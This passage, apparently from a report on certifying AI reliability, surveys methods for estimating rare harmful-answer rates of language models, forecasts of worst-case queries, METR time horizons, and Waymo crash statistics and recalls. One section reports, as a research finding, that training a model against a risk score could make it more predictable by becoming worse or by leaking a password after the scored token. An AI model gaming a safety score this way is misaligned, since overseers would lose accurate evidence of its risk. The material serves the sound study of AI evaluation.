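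Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes too much computation for routine use, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model so that it gave harmful answers more often, drew answers from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This weight is a product of ratios, one for each token, so small differences accumulate. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 tokens multiplies to about 117. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but they are less like the original model's failures and their weights are more uneven. They chose the strength automatically, using a tenth of the queries, and the chosen setting gave the lowest error for every model they tested.

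They also blended the comparison version with the original at every token, so that the tests could in principle produce any answer the original could. This keeps every weight finite, but it protects less than the drone's ordinary landings do, because the limit on the weight of a whole answer grows with each token.

Estimates from 1,000 answers per query mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Across their experiments, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Drawing 500 answers directly would produce such a failure only about 5% of the time. They also tested how often two models flattered the user or made things up, using 20 innocent but leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage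 was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

The direct counts are a weak check on the rarest failures. If one of 10,000 answers to a query is harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. The comparison excluded queries with no harmful answers in the direct count. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and the experiment could not confirm a figure that small.

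Changing the wording of a query mattered more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such jumps a little, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with high estimates produced harmful answers sooner. An estimate for one wording therefore gives little idea of the failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among untested queries, using methods that the next section explains.

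Their method requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that pays for online access to a chatbot cannot run it without the developer's help. They tested the method on single questions, with models that answer without first reasoning at length, and suggest ways to extend it to longer conversations.

### Later estimators and estimates of zero

Several groups published alternatives in 2026, each addressing a different limitation. The method of Angell and colleagues requires examples of the failure to build and tune the comparison model, and there may be none for a failure that happens once in a billion answers. Yang and colleagues instead train the comparison model on a signal related to the failure. For example, an agent must issue a delete command before it can delete a database, so a signal for the command can guide the search even if no test has yet ended in a deletion. They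 also add a training penalty that discourages the model from producing only the failures that are easiest to find.

The tests covered 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most were harmless, such as a given token appearing somewhere in the output, and were chosen because the probabilities the model assigns at each step give an accurate reference value even if the token never appears. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in outputs of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 answers to come within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Training took another 38,400 answers per event, so the method saves computing only when failures are rare enough. For a three-word sequence with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it used more than twice as much computing as direct sampling. The tests used small models and helpful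 signals, so the savings for a real safety failure could be much smaller.

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses no comparison model. It cuts an answer partway through, has the original model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours rare answers. It repeats this many times, varying how strongly the rule favours rare answers, and combines the results. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues demonstrated it on a small model that writes children's stories, measuring, for instance, how often the model produced text that was very hard to read. Yang and colleagues tested the method on their own events, with a somewhat larger computing budget than they gave their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the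 method's small edits, which seldom reach failures that look quite different from the current answer.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to partly written answers. Its program periodically groups the partial answers by how likely they look to end in the rare failure. It then copies answers in thinly populated groups, drops some from crowded ones and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but its accuracy depends heavily on which grouping is used. On a story prompt that produced a toxic ending about once in 80,000 answers, the best grouping was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient.

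The same experiment shows that a single run of an unbiased method can be far off. The best version's average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference value, but the spread between individual runs was about 1.6 times the true rate, so a developer who ran it once could easily get a figure several times too high or close to zero.

One advantage of the splitting method is that certifiers may be able to reuse its samples if a regulator widens the definition of a severe failure after testing. Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of a toxic story so that the true rate rose more than sixfold. Using the old samples, three of the four versions of their method that they tried still gave averages within about 2% of the new rate. The method of Angell and colleagues, tuned to the narrower definition, gave an average 58% too low because its comparison model had concentrated on the original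 kind of failure and seldom produced the newly added ones.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tackle the problem of missing failures directly. They measure the failure rate in a version of the model where failures are common, together with the rate at which it changes as the model moves back towards the released version, and extend the line:

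log P(released) = log P(measured) + slope × distance.

The slope is calculated from how the probability of each sampled failure changes along the way, so a single batch of about 1,000 judged answers is enough. In 41 comparisons with direct counts, 37 estimates were within a factor of three, and the worst were about eight times too low and five times too high. The method assumes that the line stays straight, and it needs the token probabilities of two versions of the model. The evidence comes from one model writing short pieces of code.

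Reichherzer and colleagues compared this with importance sampling and found the same pattern as in the drone's interference problem. On one coding task, none of the failing programs from the altered model matched those from the released one, and two importance-sampling estimates were 1.3% and 1.6% of the direct count. On another, a single rare failure had so much weight that one estimate was 11 times too high. Where the altered model reproduced nearly all the real failures, importance sampling was usually the more accurate method. The researchers could tell which situation applied only from the direct counts, which importance sampling is meant to make unnecessary.

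In the worst case, the estimate is exactly zero. Liu and colleagues tested an older method that uses a trained predictor to decide which partial answers to continue. On a query about illegal goods, it estimated a failure rate of zero in all five runs, although direct sampling put the rate at 0.25%. Sampling 1,024 answers directly, as many as the method used, would have produced between two and three failures on average.

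Parulekar and Liu found the same problem when the randomness comes from the input instead of the answer. They estimated how often a random piece of text would make a small language model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for such texts often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. An earlier benchmark had hidden this by rescaling each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. In its standard setting for cautious users, an estimate ten times too low is penalised nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high.

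The relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates decide which method looks best. The paper's own method applies splitting to the model's internal states, and its estimates are less biased but vary widely from token to token. An earlier method systematically overestimates the rarest probabilities. With roughly equal penalties, the splitting method did better on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the earlier method did better. A certifier who would rather delay a safe system than approve a dangerous one has reason to prefer the earlier method, although estimates that are always too high could lead her to reject every system she tests.

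| Method | How it reaches rare failures | What it needs | Weakness in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Altered comparison model, with weighted results | Model internals and examples of the failure | Misses failures that the altered model seldom produces |
| Yang and colleagues | Comparison model trained on a related signal | Model internals and a suitable signal | Costs more than direct sampling for commoner failures |
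| Dorman and colleagues | Repeated edits that favour rare answers | A score for each answer | Found nothing below about 1 in 100,000 in a rival's test |
| Liu and colleagues | Copying of promising partial answers | A score and, for the best results, model internals | Small gain, and wide spread between runs |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Extrapolation from a version that fails often | Token probabilities from two versions | Wrong by up to eight times |
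| Parulekar and Liu | Splitting on the model's internal states | Model internals | Large scatter between tokens |

A developer who reports a very low failure rate from any of these methods should also report how many distinct kinds of failure the samples contained, how much of the estimate came from the largest weight, and how much repeated runs disagreed. If the estimate is zero, the assessor can use only the rule of three applied to the ordinary samples.

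## Predicting extremes that testing has not reached

Tests that produce no severe failures can still help estimate how often such failures will happen. A drone that has never missed its pad by 10 metres may have missed by 2 or 3, and how quickly misses become rarer as they get larger gives some idea of how often it will miss by 10. Extrapolating this pattern takes far fewer tests than counting severe failures, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the pattern continues beyond the data, which the same tests cannot check.

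### Why the largest values follow a few shapes

Extreme value theory starts from a simple calculation. If S(x) is the probability that one result exceeds x, the largest of n independent results stays at or below x with probability

(1 − S(x))ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·S(x)).

If S(x) is the probability that a single value exceeds x, the probability that the largest of n independent values is at most x is (1 − S(x))^n. This is close to 0 where S(x) is much larger than 1/n and close to 1 where S(x) is much smaller, so the largest value usually falls where S(x) is near 1/n. The middle of the distribution, including the median, has almost no effect on it. If the distribution of the largest value, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape must be one of three types, depending on how quickly the tail thins out.

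| Tail | Typical largest value when the sample grows tenfold | Name of the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential or similar, including the bell curve | Rises by a roughly fixed amount | Gumbel |
| Power law | Grows by a fixed factor | Fréchet |
| Ends at a hard limit | Closes a fixed share of the gap to the limit | Reversed Weibull |

Suppose one drone landing in 100 misses by more than 2 metres and one in 1,000 by more than 3. If the tail is exponential, each further tenfold drop in frequency adds a metre, and a miss of more than 10 metres happens once in ten billion landings. If the tail is a power law, each tenfold drop multiplies the miss by 1.5, and a miss that large happens about once in a million. The two curves fit the data equally well and differ by only half a metre for the one-in-10,000 miss, but the rates they predict for misses of more than 10 metres differ by a factor of about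 10,000. Neither curve allows for radio interference, which can throw the drone far off the pad without affecting ordinary misses.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

A yes-or-no record of harmful answers has no near misses to extrapolate from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore gave each query a graded score. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, started from the probability p that the model's answer to a query shows the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to

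ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They score a small evaluation set, take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

The forecast for the riskiest of n queries is the score at which the line puts the share of queries scoring higher at 1/n. A straight line corresponds to the Gumbel case of extreme value theory.

If p is written as 10⁻ˣ, the line means that x shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Then x has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries would get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no harmful answers.

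Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Anthropic models, they used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, they mostly defined p as the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

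About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average error in p itself was below 0.02. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten.

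They also tried fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The bell curve's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. The difference between the two methods was much larger when they forecast how many queries would be dangerous, meaning that p exceeded a set level. The line was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the bell curve by a factor of thousands. A bell curve's fit depends mostly on the ordinary scores, which are a poor guide to the extreme ones.

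A deployment can also be risky when no single query is. The probability of at least one harmful answer to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. Forecasts of this overall probability based on 1,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

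A smaller experiment came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues drew many answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would have a p above one half. Drawing so many answers takes a lot of compute, and they suggested importance sampling as a way to estimate p with less. Angell and colleagues have since combined importance sampling with forecasts of this kind.

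Jones and colleagues list several limits of their method. They fit the line to only ten scores, so a different evaluation set can give a quite different line. They tested deployments at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, while real ones can run to billions of queries. They assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source, although attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. They also gave no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts.

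### Three sources of error in the line

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically why such a forecast goes wrong. Apart from a remainder that is small for many kinds of tail, they found that

forecast − actual worst score = rank noise + curvature − missing kinds.

Rank noise comes from the evaluation sample. The line treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but by luck it may be a one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 score. With ten points on the line, this noise makes forecasts too high on average. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from scale.

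Curvature means that the true tail bends away from a straight line. A straight-line forecast is too high if scores grow more slowly than the line, as they do when a hard limit exists, and too low if the tail is heavier than exponential.

The last term applies when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the inputs. On average, an evaluation set of 44 prompts contained 0.14 of them and a deployment set of 891 contained about three. No forecasting method could have predicted the scores of those prompts from ordinary prompts that had little in common with them.

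They also tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, with p as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, whereas Jones and colleagues had underestimated in only about a third of their forecasts. A certifier therefore cannot assume that the method errs on the safe side.

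Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, make the forecast, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. The danger is that a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks the part of each training signal that would raise a risk score.

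The main test was a game in which a small language model must not reveal a password. Training with the method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and so cut the typical error about eightfold. Ordinary safety training, which pushes the risk scores down, cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a simulated grid where an agent has to avoid traps, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for a better score.

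Results on real prompts were weaker. The first attempts on the toxic prompts left the model unable to reply properly. A gentler version preserved the model's normal answers and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, improving results on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training against a score can also make the score less informative. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password after that. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a mid-sized model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. They recommend such checks, with measurements kept out of training. They trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters and tested the trained models only on new inputs of the kinds used in training, so a certifier would still need to look for other kinds.

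### Extending a time horizon to 99%

METR's time horizon raises a similar problem, because a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths can be used to predict performance at success rates that nobody has measured. In May 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A buyer who needs 99% success has to extend the curve towards much shorter tasks.

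The simplest extension uses a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing is the same in every minute of human work that the task contains. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed this as a model of METR's data. An agent then has a half-life h, like a radioactive substance, and its success rate on a task of human length t is

p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The half-life of this exponential curve, h, is the 50% horizon. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter instead of two. It is also the curve one would expect if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one step meant failing the task. On this curve, the 99% horizon is h/69, or about 14 minutes for Mythos Preview.

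The same model puts the 80% horizon at 5 hours 9 minutes, well above METR's 3 hours 6 minutes. A logistic curve can pass through both of METR's values. METR gives the formula

horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where β is the steepness of the curve. The two values imply a β of about 0.84 and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes.

A third possibility is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts:

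p(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. Fergus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in January 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports his values of κ as about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

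| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 16 s | 4 s |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree closely down to 90%, where there are data, but differ by a factor of two at 99% and a factor of four at 99.9%.

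The 16-hour figure is only a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the constant-hazard estimate of the 99% horizon would double to 28 minutes. The logistic estimate would instead fall from 4 minutes to about 50 seconds, because the wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would make the curve flatter. A longer 50% horizon could therefore make the agent look more or less reliable on short tasks, depending on the curve used.

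Failures on very easy tasks also have a large effect on the estimated horizons. METR reanalyzed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. One of METR's alternative curves allows for such failures by capping success at 99.5%, however short the task. For Mythos Preview, a curve with that cap through the same two points gives a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes and no 99.9% horizon.

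METR also tested the curves on groups of tasks that it had left out of the fit. The logistic, capped and Weibull curves predicted the results about equally well. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate each model's steepness reliably.

The choice of curve mattered less for older models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, extended the model's logistic curve and estimated a 99% horizon of less than a minute. Assuming a constant hazard gives nearly the same estimate. Epoch AI repeated METR's caution that such estimates are unreliable.

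The gap between the 50% and 99% horizons also affects forecasts of when agents will be reliable enough for long tasks. Faisal cites a report that the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace held and the curves kept their shape, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours after about 22 months under a constant hazard and about 28 months under the logistic curve.

### Whether the hazard changes during a task

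Ruiqi Zhao disputes Ord's revised conclusion. METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks and does not follow one task from start to finish, so a falling hazard in the curve can come from differences between tasks.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are tidy, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half are messy, with a half-life of 2 hours. The failure rate within each task is constant. The agent succeeds on 73% of two-hour tasks, 58% of four-hour tasks and 50% of six-hour tasks. Treating these figures as one process makes the failure rate appear to fall over time, with 27% of attempts failing in the first two hours, 20% of the survivors failing in the next two and 14% in the two after that. The rate appears to fall because the longer successes are mostly on tidy tasks.

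Zhao shows that this ambiguity is general. Any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if the hazard differs between tasks. The same curve is also compatible with a rising hazard in a broader model, where each task has its own difficulty and the hazard can rise or fall during a task. β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter or less of the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview the ratio is 0.19, and it would be lower if the 50% horizon were above 16 hours. The model's curve is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard.

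Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard of failure stays constant, rises or falls during the task. If every task has a constant hazard, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same difficulty. The chance of two successes at a given task length therefore equals the chance of one success at double that length. If the hazard rises during a task, it equals the chance of one success at less than double the length, and if the hazard falls, at more than double.

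Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's results. It gave no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and it suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older release. In the newer release, the result depended on the source of the human times. When he kept only the tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

The test assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. To describe what happens within a task, it must also assume that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. If that is false, the result may mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, which he says he checked.

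An experiment that varies the length of one kind of task avoids part of the problem. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine language models on four kinds of artificial task with a controlled number of steps. A constant chance of failure per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so the later steps include errors that follow from earlier ones, which weakens the evidence for a rising hazard.

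Mittal's results show that assuming a constant hazard can be badly misleading. In a task where the agent follows a hidden chain of links, the model Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded at two and four steps and succeeded 87% of the time at eight. With a constant hazard, its success rate at sixteen steps would be 0.87², or about 76%, but the actual rate was 13%. The published rates for this task are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 runs, but chance could hardly explain a gap that large.

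The dispute over hazards matters less for estimating a 99% horizon than for supervising a long task. The success rate on five-minute tasks is the same whatever mechanism produces it, and a Weibull curve can fit the results well even if Ord's explanation of it is wrong. But a supervisor should do most of the checking late in the task if the hazard rises, and early if it falls.

### Measuring a 99% horizon directly

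The safest way to learn the 99% horizon is to measure success on many tasks near that length. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is about the number the rule of three requires for an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update added much longer tasks. These help measure the 50% horizon of the strongest models, but the 99% horizon probably lies among tasks of a few minutes.

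Measuring a 99% horizon also requires tasks with far less than 1% label noise, the share of results that are wrong because a task is broken or unfair or the scoring program errs. If 2% of the tasks are impossible to pass, a perfect agent scores 98%, and the 99% horizon comes out as zero for every model. A few broken tasks in a hundred barely change a 50% horizon.

Diversity matters because task length affects some kinds of work more than others. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models three times each on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. METR found that horizons for computer tasks that rely on reading the screen were 40 to 100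 times shorter than for software tasks. A 99% horizon measured on one kind of work would therefore be weak evidence about another, so a buyer would need the 300 tasks to come from the work the agent will do.

Even 300 suitable tasks may not be enough to show that a good agent is reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would complete all 300 without a failure in only about 22% of such tests.

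## What road records of driverless cars can and cannot show

Waymo's taxis drove 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, the largest published road record of any driverless fleet. That is enough to estimate the rate of ordinary crashes closely, but deaths are so rare that their rate remains very uncertain.

### Deciding which crashes count

The main outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. It compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The taxis covered about 50 million miles. Counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police, they had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so the taxis' rate was 68% lower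 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

Human drivers and operators of driverless cars follow different crash-reporting rules. A human driver usually has to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than a set amount of damage, which was $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. From 2021, an NHTSA order required operators of driverless cars to report any physical contact, so their crash records include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. NHTSA raised the threshold in June 2025, after the study period.

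Teoh and colleagues therefore had to sort the reports by hand. They began with 1,692 records from all operators, many of them duplicates, which covered 977 incidents. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the operator's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its side. They always counted an airbag deployment, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

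They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted the maybes to be cautious, which left 159 crashes. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them with no driver on board. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes before the sorting, and the result depends heavily on how many of those are counted.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for human drivers |
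|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All 372 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. If the human rate included the crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported, it would be about 8.3 per million miles, and Waymo's 7.45 would be about 10% lower. The 95% interval reflects only chance variation in the number of crashes, and the table shows that the researchers' judgement affects the result far more.

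Teoh and colleagues checked that judgement against signs in the reports that the police had been involved. These appeared in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the "no" crashes. Because the "no" group is so large, these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 counted, although Teoh and colleagues concluded that they had probably counted too many. If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their crashes would count and their rate would be 59% lower than the human rate. Police may also attend a trivial scrape because the car has no driver, so 83 could be too many. On either count, Waymo's taxis crashed much less often than human drivers.

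### Results by city and type of crash

The percentages for single cities are less reliable than the total. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and 3% higher in the paper, apparently because of rounding. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and the 95% interval for Waymo's rate there runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

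San Francisco has enough miles, but its human benchmark is doubtful. Waymo's crash rate there was 1.56 per million miles, not far above its 1.10 in Phoenix. The human rate was 2.40, about half of Phoenix's 4.63, so most of the difference between the two cities' percentages comes from the human rates. Arizona's lower damage threshold puts more small crashes into its police records. The human rate for San Francisco also covers a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

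Data are also sparse for some types of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did with human drivers, but the interval includes no difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the rate for human drivers, with an interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

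Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, based on 14 Waymo crashes. Part of this gap arises because an empty car has fewer people to hurt. The taxi was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. About 81% of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the taxi had passengers.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo regularly updates a web page with its mileage and crash rates. Up to June 2026, its cars had 0.01 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Waymo puts this at 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo.

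Waymo calculates its intervals with the exact Poisson method. For three crashes, that method gives a 95% interval of about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The company reported reductions of 92% at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million, but a difference that small is well within the interval and doesn't show that the cars are getting safer.

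Waymo needs the police report to count a crash as serious, and marks the crash as unknown if it cannot get the report before publication. Two more serious crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 91%, so the number of unknown crashes matters.

Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury is 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the human benchmark of 3.77. Teoh and colleagues found a similar reduction of 81% in the IIHS study, but both the Waymo rate and the human benchmark are more than twice as high in Waymo's analysis. Waymo counts any alleged injury and raises the police figures to allow for unreported injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

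The human benchmark also depends on location. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, five times the figure in the IIHS study. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Waymo uses county records and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas where people crash more often. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that much of the result comes from an adjustment designed by the company being assessed. Waymo does publish the data needed to reproduce the adjustment.

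Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports Waymo's view that the IIHS study validates its earlier analysis. The study supports the finding that Waymo crashes less often, because it used a different counting method. But both analyses rely on the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA and the miles Waymo says it drove. NHTSA can investigate an operator that fails to report crashes, whereas no national rule requires Waymo to report its mileage.

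### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a driverless car in the reports up to the end of 2024. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that RAND used, about 0.5 deaths would be expected in 50 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would therefore have no deaths over that distance about 58% of the time. With no deaths in 50 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

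At 271 million miles, the same human rate gives about three deaths, and a fleet that matched human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of having none. Even without a death, the mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately. It says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison and plans to add the category later. But the three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so at most three crashes were fatal, unless one of the unknown cases was too.

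| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

None of these bounds is below 1.09. However, the national rate is a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved, and it includes freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The human data in the IIHS study contain 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on the kinds of road that Waymo used, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Compared with that rate, zero or one fatal crash would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than local drivers, but two or three would not. A certifier should therefore ask Waymo how many fatal crashes its cars have been in.

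For other evidence about deaths, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation tests how Waymo's software would handle mistakes that people make, such as speeding or driving drunk, but it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make. Similarly, Waymo's low rate of serious injuries suggests a low death rate only if its rare failures kill about as large a share of their victims as ordinary crashes do.

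### The recalls

Manufacturers recall driverless cars to fix safety defects, often with a software update. Waymo has issued several recalls since late 2025, most of them for dangerous behaviour that had caused few or no collisions.

The school-bus recall arose from a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. The cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove past while its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault led to 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and announced a recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal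 school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts because it believed the update was sufficient.

A year later, NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

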